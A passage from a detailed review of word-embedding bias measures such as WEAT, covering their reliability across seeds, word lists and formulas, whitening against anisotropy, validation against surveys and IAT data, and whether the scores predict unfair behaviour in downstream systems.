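The mixture is more misleading for race, because WEAT compares names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and readers will take a high score as a sign of hostility. A Black name may be rare in a city's tweets because few Black people live there, because White residents ignore those who do, or because the name has gone out of fashion. It can be rare for any of these reasons without anyone writing a hostile word. A city whose residents often mention Black names to insult people could also get a lower score than one whose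 residents mention them rarely and kindly. This danger seems real, because areas with more racial resentment had lower scores in the tweets that van Loon and colleagues studied.

Rarity and hostility also call for different responses. A newspaper that hardly mentions Black people could change which stories it covers, but more coverage would not help if the existing stories were contemptuous. An editor would need to know how often the names appear and, separately, what the paper says when they do.

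## Do scores hold when word lists, training runs and models change?

Rerunning a WEAT calculation on the original vectors checks it for mistakes. GESIS did this for its tutorial and reproduced the maths and arts result. Repeating a study on new data tests whether the result holds beyond the original data. Caliskan and colleagues, for example, did not find the age result again in Google News. But a changed score doesn't prove that the measure failed, because news articles may treat old people more kindly than the web does.

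A measure is reliable if its scores hold steady under changes that should make no difference. Training starts from random vectors, and a finding about sexism should not depend on them. It also should not depend much on whether a researcher represents gender with *uncle* and *aunt* or with *boy* and *girl*. If the score changes in these cases, the problem is with the measure.

### Random starts, word choice and formulas

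Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, used methods that psychologists routinely use to test the reliability of questionnaires. They trained word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, AskScience and AskHistorians. For each combination of method and corpus, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting vectors. They measured the gender association of occupations, adjectives and other words with 23 gender pairs and three formulas. The first formula subtracts a word's cosine with the female member of a pair from its cosine with the male member. The second is RIPA. The third subtracts the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean female from the share that lean male.

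| What changed | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Intraclass correlation | Above 0.6 for most words and gender pairs |
| Words within a list, or gender pairs | Cronbach's alpha | 0.7 or more for most lists and for the 23 pairs |
| Formula | Intraclass correlation | Low for most words and gender pairs |

The formula caused the most variation. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured, so 1 means perfect agreement. By the guidelines Du and colleagues cite, values between 0.5 and 0.75 are only moderate. A coefficient just above 0.6 therefore leaves a fair amount of noise, which averaging over several training runs would reduce. Rare words had lower coefficients. In the word2vec embeddings of Wikipedia, 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary had coefficients below 0.5, ten times the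 share among 10,000 common words.

Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items on a list behave alike. If all the items vary equally, it depends only on their number n and the average correlation r between them:

α = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A long list can reach a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated. An alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation of about 0.23 with eight words, but only about 0.09 with 23 gender pairs. An acceptable alpha for the 23 pairs therefore supports averaging all of them, but it is little evidence that one or two pairs would give reliable scores.

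Alpha also depended on the corpus. The maths list had a high alpha in AskScience but a low and erratic one in AskHistorians, perhaps because historians who write "in addition" or "large numbers" are rarely discussing mathematics.

Despite the low agreement between formulas, their scores were highly correlated in the same paper, with coefficients from 0.836 for RIPA and the neighbour count to 0.923 for RIPA and the cosine difference. The correlations and the intraclass correlation seem to measure different things. The correlations appear to compare words, so high values mean that the formulas put *nurse* and *engineer* in much the same order. The intraclass correlation measures whether the formulas' scores for a single word change in the same way when the gender pair changes. It is also lower when the formulas' scores differ in scale. If one formula always gave exactly five times the score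 of another, their correlation would be 1 but their intraclass correlation only about 0.38. A ranking of occupations may therefore hold under a different formula even though a statement about how biased *nurse* is does not.

Du and colleagues also looked for the causes of unreliability and found that the choice between word2vec and GloVe accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in how well the formulas agreed on a word, while the choice of corpus accounted for less than 3 per cent. They used default settings for both methods, so their results don't show which is more reliable in general.

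### Seed words

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 much-cited papers on bias. The sources of these words included lists borrowed from psychologists, crowd workers, and names and occupations in government statistics. They argued that the lists can carry biases of their own, and that the choice of words, their pairing and the similarity between two lists can all make a measurement unstable.

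In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues tried to reproduce this work. They had the catalogue of lists but none of the original code, so they wrote their own from the description in the paper and filled the gaps through a long email exchange with Antoniak. They used the same corpora, which included 8,888 *New York Times* articles from spring 2016 and reviews from the book site Goodreads, and trained word2vec on 20 resampled versions of each. They reproduced most of the results but not the vocabulary sizes, and they counted slightly fewer words in every corpus. Their vocabulary size for Wikipedia was much closer to the official figure than the original paper's, so the discrepancy doesn't count against the reproduction.

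One experiment took six lists of female words meant to represent women from different papers, including those of Bolukbasi and Caliskan, and measured how close each list's average vector was to *unpleasantness*. The similarity varied greatly from list to list within the same Goodreads reviews. A researcher asking whether romance readers write about women more pleasantly than history readers do could get quite different answers depending on the list used.

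Van der Togt and colleagues used Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to find a gender direction in the *Times* articles, then ranked the whole vocabulary along it. The male end included *his* and *himself*, but also *pitcher*, *catcher*, *harvey* and *matz*, presumably because Matt Harvey and Steven Matz were pitching for the New York Mets. The female end included *she* and *pregnant*, but also *prescription*, *water* and *food*. In a small corpus, the gender direction partly separates sports coverage from health coverage, so any baseball word would score as male, whoever the article was about.

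This method also depends on how the words are paired. When the researchers shuffled the gender pairs, so that *she* might be paired with *father*, the direction no longer neatly separated male words from female ones. WEAT avoids this problem because it averages each list.

An axis between two word lists is a poor scale for comparing other words when the lists resemble each other. Antoniak and Mimno devised a measure called coherence, which ranks the vocabulary along the axis between two lists and compares the average ranks of their words. In the reproduction, lists with very different meanings had high coherence, while lists of Black and White names had extremely low coherence. The names are all used in similar ways, and some appeared in both lists. In the race tests of 2017, the names were the targets and the axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.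 It does apply to studies that rank occupations or adjectives by their closeness to Black or White names.

### Individual cosines instead of averages

WEAT calculates its effect size from averages of cosine similarities. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) argue in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* that this creates false confidence, because the averages vary far less than the individual similarities.

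They base their case partly on a simulation with two sets of eight target words and two sets of eight attribute words that have no real association. They drew all 256 cosines at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. They repeated this 10,000 times and report that about 38 per cent of the effect sizes were at least as extreme as 1.27. If so, most published WEAT scores would not be unusual even without a real association.

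This figure can't be right for WEAT's d. In the simulation, every target word's association is drawn independently from the same distribution, so an ordinary t-test applies. With eight words in each set, a d of 1.27 corresponds to a t of about 3.1, and chance alone produces a t that large less than 1 per cent of the time. Their permutation test on a random sample with a d of 1.27 gave almost the same result, a p-value of 0.0086. The axis on their plot of simulated scores also runs to 5, although d can't exceed 2. They probably divided by something other than WEAT's standard deviation.

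Their complaint about averaging is stronger without the simulation. Few readers would guess from the d of 1.27 in that same random sample how small the underlying differences were. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in average cosine between the two sets of target words was 0.005 to 0.061 for the A words and −0.03 to 0.009 for the B words.

As an alternative they fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the individual distances between words, where distance is 1 minus the cosine. It sorts the attribute words into four categories for each target word. For *muslim*, these are stereotypes of Muslims, stereotypes of other religions, neutral words, and words about ordinary human activities such as *eat* and *visitor*. For a target word w and an attribute word from the first category, the model is

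distance ~ Normal(a_w, σ), where a_w ~ Normal(ā, σ_a)

Here a_w is the average distance of w from its own stereotypes, and ā is the same average for the whole list of target words. The other three categories have their own averages. Because the model estimates the word and list averages together, it pulls the estimate for a word with little data towards the average for its list. The model gives a range of plausible values for each average, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used 89 per cent intervals.

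These intervals were fairly wide, and for many lists they overlapped:

| Target words | Embedding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Google News, GloVe, Reddit | Associated words slightly closer than neutral ones |
| Maths and arts | Reddit | No systematic difference |
| Religions | Google News, GloVe, Reddit | A religion's own stereotypes no closer than other religions' |
| Races | Google News, GloVe | The same |
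| Gender | Reddit | Both genders' stereotypes much closer than neutral words, with little difference between them |

In the last row, which covers gender words in the Reddit embedding, the average distance was about 0.6 for stereotypes and 0.9 for the control words. *She* was about as close to *manager* and *soldier* as to *nurse* and *secretary*, because all of these words refer to people. Without control words, a researcher might have taken its closeness to *nurse* and *secretary* as proof of sexism.

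The results weaken claims based on average closeness to stereotypes, such as those made with the Mean Average Cosine measure (MAC), which doesn't separate a religion's own stereotypes from the others. They weaken WEAT less, because it already compares two sets of attribute words. Overlap between two intervals is also weak evidence of no difference, since the interval for the difference can exclude zero even when the separate intervals overlap. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak call this comparison a crude approximation. If the flower test, which nobody doubts, shows only a slight difference under their model, a slight difference for race doesn't show that there is no association.

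Word choice is also a problem for the controls. The list of "neutral" words, used for both religion and gender, includes *eid*, the name of two Muslim festivals, along with *militias* and *despicable*. The model also gives each target word its own average but treats attribute words within a category as interchangeable. If *greedy* is far from every other word, it will affect the results for all the religions at once, so the intervals may be too narrow.

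The model's results for single words are more useful. *Muslim* was closest to the stereotypes of Muslims, while *priest* was closest to the words for ordinary human activities. After hard debiasing, the averages for the religion lists looked neutral, but *muslim* was as close to the stereotypes as before.

### Requirements for comparing embeddings

Researchers often want to compare bias between embeddings, or in one embedding before and after debiasing. Schröder and colleagues proposed two formal requirements for a score that supports such comparisons.

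Comparability requires the score to have the same maximum and minimum whatever the attribute words and however the embedding arranges them. Otherwise, a score of 0.2 might be extreme in one model and mild in another. Trustworthiness requires the score to indicate no bias only if every target word is equally close to all the groups.

| Score | Comparable | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Association s of a single word | No | Yes |
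| WEAT effect size d | Yes | No |
| DirectBias | Yes | No |

The association s is zero exactly when a word is equally close to both attribute sets, which makes it trustworthy in that sense. But its maximum is |â − b̂|, the distance between the averages of the two attribute sets, and that differs between models. Schröder and colleagues report maximums from 0.198 for a small version of RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) to 5.206 for XLNet, another language model. The XLNet figure must come from a different calculation, because two averages of unit vectors can't be more than 2 apart. The formula for the maximum doesn't depend on that figure.

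The effect size, d, can be zero even when every target word is biased. If the two X words have associations of 0.10 and −0.10, and so do the two Y words, the averages are equal and d is 0. If all the target words have the same association, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined, even in an embedding with no bias. DirectBias fails because its gender direction may not capture gender, as in the paper's two-dimensional example.

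Defenders of WEAT could reply that it was never meant to meet the trustworthiness requirement. It tests whether two sets differ in one particular way, and a d of zero is a correct answer if they don't. That reply is fair for a researcher testing a single hypothesis, but anyone who makes it must accept that a low d can't certify that a model is free of bias.

Schröder and colleagues call comparability a necessary condition, and d meets it only because its limits are fixed. Meeting it isn't enough to rank models by bias, because d ignores the absolute size of the associations. A d of 1.5 in one model and 1.2 in another therefore doesn't show that the first is more biased.

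### From words to sentences

Contextual models give a word a vector only within a sentence, so researchers must also choose the sentence. In 2019, May and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put each word into a template such as "This is [word]", took the model's vector for the sentence, and calculated d as usual. The templates are meant to add no meaning of their own.

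Guo and Caliskan (2021) took the opposite approach in the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), drawing on thousands of real sentences and treating context as a random effect. They treated each selection of sentences as one of many possible studies and combined the studies' effect sizes into a weighted average, as medical researchers combine trials. The spread of the effect sizes shows how much the association depends on context, which a single template can't show. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that the final result is still a single number made from averages. They also cite a 2022 review by Husse and Spitz, who found the results of such tests inconsistent and sensitive to minor design choices.

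The Multilevel Embedding Association Test in *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) reports the usual score along with two more detailed levels of results. Level 1 is the ordinary d. Level 2 gives a separate effect size for each set of target words, showing, for example, whether young people's names are closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, without reference to old people's names. It uses the calculation that Caliskan and colleagues applied to single occupations in WEFAT, except that it first averages each attribute word's cosines over all the words in the target set. Level 3 gives the average cosines. The table shows five of the 2017 tests on the original GloVe vectors. Every Level 1 result is statistically significant, and an asterisk marks the significant results at Level 2.

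| Test (X / Y, A / B) | Level 1 | X alone | Y alone | X with A, B | Y with A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.60* | −0.69* | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.13 |
| European- / African-American names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.31 | 0.12, 0.09 | −0.01, 0.00 |
| Men's / women's names, career / family | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.23 |
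| Maths / arts, male / female terms | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.23, 0.24 |
| Young / old people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.02 |

Only two of the ten tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, had X significantly closer to A and Y significantly closer to B at Level 2. Women's names were close to family words, but men's names were not significantly closer to career words than to family words. Old people's names were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but by a smaller margin than young people's names. In the maths and arts test, a d of 1.05 came from differences of about 0.01 in the average cosines.

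African-American names were hardly similar to either list, with average similarities between −0.01 and 0.02 in all three race tests. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that the names were too rare in the training text. They conclude that more representative data might reduce the score better than filtering out offensive text, which can also remove writing by minority groups.

The Level 2 permutation test shuffles the attribute words, and some tests have only eight of these in each set, so a result that isn't significant may reflect a short list rather than a missing association. But Level 2 can prevent mistakes about trends, such as reading a rise in d as a revival of sexism. In embeddings of English books from different decades, neither maths nor arts had a significant Level 2 association with either gender in any decade from the 1940s on, even though the d for maths and arts rose from 0.07 around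 1960 to 1.25 in the 1990s.

Templates meant to be neutral can reverse a test's result. Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on pictures of White and Black people. With single pleasant and unpleasant words, d was 1.05 in favour of White people. When they put "a picture that brings to mind" before each word, d was −1.20, in favour of Black people. Both results were significant, so a researcher who tried only one version would have reported a clear racial preference.

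### Crowded vectors

A more basic obstacle in the smallest version of GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, is extreme anisotropy, or crowding. With the "This is" template, the average cosines between the target and attribute words were all between 0.97 and 0.99, and flowers were about as close to *filth* as to *rainbow*. The effect size was 0.42 for flowers and insects, which was not significant, and −0.20 for instruments and weapons. In the largest version, whose average cosines were between 0.18 and 0.49, the same tests gave 1.65 and 0.95.

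High cosines alone would not spoil the test. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their cosine is 0. Adding to both a vector of length 10 that is at right angles to each raises their cosine to 100/101, or 0.99. If the two original vectors pointed in opposite directions, the same addition would raise their cosine from −1 to 99/101, or 0.98. The range from −1 to 1 shrinks to between 0.98 and 1, but all differences between cosines shrink by the same factor, so d does not change. However, if words also differ in how far they extend along the dominant directions, the cosines mostly reflect those differences, which may have nothing to do with pleasantness.

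Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tried to remove the crowding with a method called ZCA whitening. They took up to 100,000 samples from Wikipedia, calculated the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction, and transformed every vector x:

z = Σ^(−1/2) × (x − μ)

Whitening shifts the vectors so that their mean is zero and rescales them so that they have the same spread in every direction. If their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, whitening divides their values by 10 along the first and doubles them along the second. ZCA is the whitening method that changes the vectors least.

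The researchers ran the ten original tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Two of the models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa retrained with SimCSE, a method that pushes vectors apart. Of the 70 combinations, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in the three race tests. For GloVe, d in the first names test fell from 0.95 to 0.24. (The starting score is lower than the 1.41 of 2017 because this was a smaller GloVe embedding, with 100 numbers per word, trained on 6 billion words.)

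These counts understate some changes and overstate others. Ono and colleagues report that 29 combinations either changed in significance or stayed significant while d shifted by more than 0.5. This count excludes six combinations that shifted by more than 0.5 but were not significant before or after, including two gender tests in which GPT-2's score changed sign. With those six included, half of the 70 scores changed substantially.

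But two of the eight losses in the race tests may be duplicates. The two tests with names from the hiring experiment are supposed to use different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and in 2017 they gave 1.50 and 1.28. Here the two scores match each other to two decimal places in GloVe and in word2vec, before and after whitening. The researchers may have used the same lists for both tests.

### Flowers as a check

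Nobody knows the true racial association in an embedding, so the fall from 0.95 to 0.24 alone can't show whether whitening removed an error or a real association. Flowers, insects, instruments and weapons make a better check because any text by English speakers should associate flowers and instruments with pleasant words more strongly than it does insects and weapons. The table shows d before and after whitening, and the average cosine between random vectors before whitening, which measures crowding.

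| Model | Average cosine | Flowers / insects | Instruments / weapons | First names test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 1.54 → 1.32 | 1.63 → 1.03 | 0.67 → 0.22 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1.17 → 1.18 | 1.30 → 1.16 | 0.95 → 0.24 |
| SimCSE BERT | 0.386 | 1.18 → 1.26 | 1.25 → 1.34 | 0.50 → 0.32 |
| SimCSE RoBERTa | 0.475 | 1.23 → 1.23 | 1.47 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.93 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.69 → 1.10 | 0.34 → 1.11 | 0.55 → −0.30 |
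| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.87 → 1.26 | 0.11 → 0.81 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.25 → 1.13 | −0.87 → 1.05 | 1.24 → 0.57 |

Whitening seems to correct the scores of the three most crowded models. Before whitening, GPT-2's scores favoured weapons over musical instruments, and none of the three models' scores significantly favoured instruments. Afterwards, all three models passed both checks. Whitening also raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and people's judgments of how related two words are, from 0.263 to 0.620 on a standard set of word pairs. If a model's raw vectors fail the weapons test, a social bias score computed from them is unreliable, whatever its p-value.

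The evidence is much weaker for static embeddings. GloVe and word2vec passed both checks before whitening, so there was no visible error to correct. Whitening brought GloVe closer to human judgments of word similarity, but it brought word2vec closer on one set of word pairs and further away on another. Word2vec was already hardly crowded, yet its score for maths and arts dropped from 0.97 to 0.09. In the SimCSE version of RoBERTa, whitening almost eliminated the association favouring instruments over weapons, which is clearly an error introduced by whitening.

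The GloVe result for names is harder to dismiss, because the same whitening did not change the flower score and barely lowered the instrument score. Word frequency is a good candidate for the cause, since it dominated the main directions of the vectors in shuffled text, and whitening shrinks those directions. African-American names are rarer than European-American ones, so part of the original 0.95 may have come from their rarity. But if people write about the two groups differently in ways that affect many words, a real association could also lie along a main direction, and whitening would shrink that too. Whitening an embedding of shuffled text, and one of text with a known association added, would help to separate the two explanations.

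Whitening also adds choices of its own. The result may depend on the texts used to estimate Σ and on a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and Ono and colleagues did not vary either. Nor does whitening settle how to put words into context. They averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences, while Wolfe and colleagues used the "This is" template, and both worked with the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 and the 2017 word lists:

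| Test | "This is" template | Wikipedia sentences | Wikipedia sentences, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| European- / African-American names | 0.23 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Mental / physical disease | −1.20 | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| Young / old people's names | −0.44 | 1.25 | 1.15 |

Depending on the procedure, the same model associates mental illness with permanence, with transience, or with neither. The first two results are statistically significant.

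Ono and colleagues advise researchers to report both raw and whitened scores. The flower and weapon tests give a reason to prefer the whitened score for the crowded models. There is no such reason yet for GloVe, so 0.95 and 0.24 are both defensible measures of how strongly it associates European-American names with pleasant words.

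## Do scores match what people believe and how AI systems behave?

Evidence from outside the embedding could help a researcher decide how much to trust GloVe's raw and whitened scores for names. If a score measures what a society believes, it should correlate with surveys, employment figures or IAT results. If it predicts unfairness in AI systems, systems built on high-scoring embeddings should treat people more unequally than those built on low-scoring ones.

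### A century of jobs and adjectives

With WEFAT, Caliskan and colleagues compared occupations in one embedding with employment figures for one year. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, made similar comparisons for most of the twentieth century. They used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American books and other historical texts. For the present they used the Google News vectors. Their measure of a word's gender bias is

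bias(w) = |w − m| − |w − f|

where m is the average vector of words for men, f is the average vector of words for women, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. A positive value means that the word lies closer to the women's words. For ethnic groups they replaced the gender words with common surnames.

| Embedding | Outside evidence | Compared across | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | Women's share of each job, 2015 | Occupations | 0.71 |
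| Google News | Hispanic share of each job, 2010 | Occupations | 0.53 |
| Google News | Asian share of each job, 2010 | Occupations | 0.25 |
| Each decade, 1910–1990 | Women's share of each job in that decade | Occupations | 0.35 or more |
| 1970s and 1990s | People's gender ratings, 1977 and 1990 | 230 adjectives | 0.31 or more |
| Matching decades | Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933–1969 | Traits | 0.38 |
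| Change over the period | Change in those stereotypes, 1933 to 1969 | Traits | 0.69 |

Every correlation is statistically significant, but some samples are small. Judging by the p-values, the correlation for Asian workers is based on about 64 occupations, and the one for changing stereotypes of Chinese people is based on only about a dozen traits.

A correlation of 0.71 accounts for half of the variation between occupations, and one of 0.35 for about 12 per cent. Garg and colleagues also fitted a single formula to convert scores into women's share of a job in any decade. It accounted for 24 per cent of the variation, compared with 30 per cent when they added a separate term for each decade. They conclude that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women whatever the decade. This is reasonable for averages over many jobs, but an estimate for a single job, such as the share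 of bakers who were women in 1930, could easily be far from the true figure.

In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of women and men lay closer to the men's words. This may reflect a stereotype of workers as male. Word frequency may also contribute, as Valentini and colleagues found that it affects straight-line distances as well as cosines.

The study also bears on whether the vectors reflect stereotypes or just the numbers of women and men in each job, which Bolukbasi and colleagues left open. Garg and colleagues compared the crowd workers' ratings from that earlier work with the Google News vectors. The ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the embedding's bias, and women's share of the jobs for 45 per cent. They then removed the part of both the ratings and the bias scores that women's share could predict. The remainders had a correlation of 0.81, so jobs that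 people rated as more feminine than women's share predicted were usually also closer to women in the embedding than that share predicted. In the preprint of the study, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put the ratings and women's share into one regression, and only the ratings remained significant.

This is good evidence that embeddings capture stereotypes as well as facts, but it probably overstates the role of stereotypes. The news archive covers many years, while the employment figures cover only 2015. When the facts are measured this poorly, some of their effect can be misattributed to stereotypes.

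The results for adjectives are weaker, and Garg and colleagues describe the match as noisy. In 1950 the adjectives most associated with women included *delicate* and *sweet*, which fit a familiar stereotype, but also *transparent*, *colorless* and *tasteless*. They advise against dwelling on the rank of any single word. For example, *hysterical* was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and outside the top hundred in 1990, but in the Google News vectors it is still more associated with women than *emotional* is.

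Comparisons across decades are the weakest evidence because they cover so few decades. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average occupation moved closer to the women's words as women's share of the jobs rose. Almost anything else that rose steadily over that period would also match the embeddings. The changes in individual stereotypes of Chinese people are a better test, because a match requires some traits to rise while others fall, but a dozen traits are too few to support a firm conclusion.

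*Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) tracks how 14 groups, including Irish, old and poor people, were associated with 14,000 words and a subset of 600 traits in English-language books since 1800. The embeddings draw on 850 billion words, but these cover only twenty decades, and nobody surveyed stereotypes in 1850. Researchers studying the nineteenth century therefore have to assume that books reflected beliefs then much as they did in the few later decades with surveys. That is a large assumption, because the people who wrote books in 1850 were a small and unusual part of the population.

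### Twenty-five languages

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared languages instead of decades. They had career and gender IAT scores for 657,335 people in 39 countries, with a median of 1,145 people per country. For each country's main language, they calculated a WEAT effect size from an embedding trained on that language's Wikipedia. First names don't translate, so they used words such as *man* and *woman*. Native speakers translated nearly all of the word lists.

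In Wikipedia embeddings for 25 languages, WEAT scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the average IAT scores of people in the countries where each language dominates. In embeddings of film and television subtitles, available for 20 of the languages, the correlation was 0.50. These figures are imprecise because they rest on so few languages. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Wikipedia correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.74.

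Lewis and Lupyan also compared British and American English to test a preregistered hypothesis. Across 31 IATs, on topics from rich and poor to winter and summer, the country whose English had the stronger association also tended to have the stronger IAT result, with a correlation of about 0.3.

People also stated directly how strongly they associated career and family with men or women. These answers had no reliable correlation with the WEAT scores (0.34 for Wikipedia and −0.08 for subtitles). However, the interval around 0.34 runs from −0.06 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be as high as the one for the IAT. The results therefore don't establish that embeddings capture implicit bias but not explicit bias.

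The correlation with the IAT doesn't show that language causes the bias. Lupyan told Carnegie Mellon University that the relationship persists under various controls, which suggests a causal influence. Lewis and Lupyan are more cautious in their paper, where they write that the same correlation would appear if language merely reflected stereotypes people already held. Wealth may also be a common cause, because in their data the languages of richer countries had stronger associations between men and careers (a correlation of 0.58). The 25 languages also aren't fully independent. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related and spoken in neighbouring countries, so they would probably have similar scores anyway.

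A much simpler measure, the proportion of a language's job titles that have separate forms for men and women, like *waiter* and *waitress*, did as well as the embeddings. It had a correlation of 0.57 with the IAT scores. The two measures together predicted the scores better than either did alone, accounting for 45 per cent of the variation between languages. The embeddings therefore seem to contain some information about people's associations that the job titles don't.

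### From national averages to individual writers

None of these correlations shows that a score is valid for one text or one author. Lewis and Lupyan's figures make it possible to estimate how much is lost between the national average and the individual. The countries' average IAT scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03, after adjustment for age and sex, while individuals' scores had one of about 0.36. Suppose someone tries to predict each person's score from the WEAT score of the national language, in a sample with equally many people from each country. The expected correlation is the one across countries multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations:

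0.48 × 0.03 / 0.36 = 0.04

This accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation between people. Even a measure that predicted every national average perfectly would correlate at only about 0.08 with individuals' scores. Averaging over a thousand people cancels out nearly all the differences between individuals within a country, and the national average that remains is easier to predict.

A correlation across countries can also have a different cause from one across people. Age correlated only 0.06 with IAT scores across individuals, but a country's median age correlated 0.64 with its average score, even after Lewis and Lupyan adjusted for the ages of the test-takers. Something about living in an older country seems to affect people's scores regardless of their own age. Similarly, van Loon and colleagues found correlations across American cities that mostly disappeared once they controlled for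 how often people mentioned Black names.

The reporters on an American newspaper all write in English, so a result about differences between languages can't distinguish between them. An embedding trained on the newspaper would also reflect the people they quote and the events they cover. Garg and colleagues found that, in embeddings of the *New York Times* for each year from 1988 to 2005, words for Islam were more associated with terrorism than words for Christianity were, and that the association grew after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. They discuss this as a change in attitudes. Attitudes may well have changed, but the newspaper would have had to report the attacks even if its staff's attitudes had stayed the same.

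To validate a score for newspapers, a researcher would need scores for many newspapers and an independent assessment of each, such as readers' judgements of its articles. To validate a score for authors, the researcher would need many authors who had each written enough text to train embeddings on and had also answered questions about their beliefs.

### Embeddings and unequal errors

By 2020, engineers were also using WEAT to decide whether a debiasing method had worked. This assumes that an embedding with a lower score will produce a fairer system. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models.

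They made many versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings, some less biased than the original and some more. One method changed the training text, for instance by removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper". The other changed the finished vectors, moving *she* away from *housekeeper* and towards *analyst*, or the reverse. They chose methods that rearrange whole clusters of words, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that removing a gender direction leaves the clusters largely intact. For each version, they calculated the WEAT score, trained a system on the vectors, and measured how unequal its errors were.

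The systems did two tasks, coreference resolution and hate speech detection. In coreference resolution, a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased program might fail to link *she* to *farmer* in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". In hate speech detection, the researchers compared how well a program recognised abuse of different groups. They used two measures for each task. For hate speech, these were recall, the share of hateful tweets that the program catches, and precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful.

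If WEAT predicted unfairness, its correlation with the gap between groups would be clearly positive in every row of this table.

| Task and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference in English, gender | Moderate positive | None |
| Hate speech in English, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech in Spanish, gender | None | Negative for precision |
| Hate speech in Spanish, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall with one method only |

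For English hate speech, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers changed the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text, a difference that isn't visible in the overall results. Performance also depended on the choice of embedding. Before any changes, and with the same tweets, precision was 10 points higher for abuse of men than for abuse of women in the fastText systems, but 4 points lower in the word2vec systems.

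Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise engineers to measure bias in the application itself. The advice is sound, but their experiment doesn't prove that vectors are irrelevant to fairness. The English gender tests in WEAT concern careers, science and the arts, which have little to do with abuse on Twitter. Coreference, which also involves occupations, matched the tests best and was the only task with a clear positive result. Using the effect size d may also have hidden a relationship, since d can stay almost the same when the vectors change a lot. It would have been useful to also correlate the errors with the undivided difference in cosines.

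These objections might justify using some intrinsic measure for some task, but not reporting a lower d as proof that a system is fairer. Prost and colleagues had already found that hard debiasing widened the gap between women and men in a system that predicted occupations.

Defenders of embedding tests rely mainly on evidence about people. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* cites research in which static embeddings captured biases similar to attitudes measured directly in people. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still call WEAT a good descriptive measure for human texts, though their own experiments didn't test that use.

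The evidence against embeddings is stronger for systems that use the vectors to make decisions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan of programs that use embeddings to retrieve résumés. The programs favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of comparisons, and Black men fared worst. When a program ranks résumés by their vectors, bias in the vectors can bias the ranking without any further training. But the audit measured the rankings directly, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend, so it doesn't show that a WEAT score would have predicted them.

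### Asking a chatbot to sort words

Companies often keep the vectors inside their large language models private, so outsiders can't run WEAT on them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, devised a test that needs only a prompt. It gives the model a shuffled list of words such as *home*, *wedding* and *management*, and tells it to write one of two names, Julia or Ben, after each word. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give the score as

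score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

If a model gives Ben three of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, its score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.14. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time.

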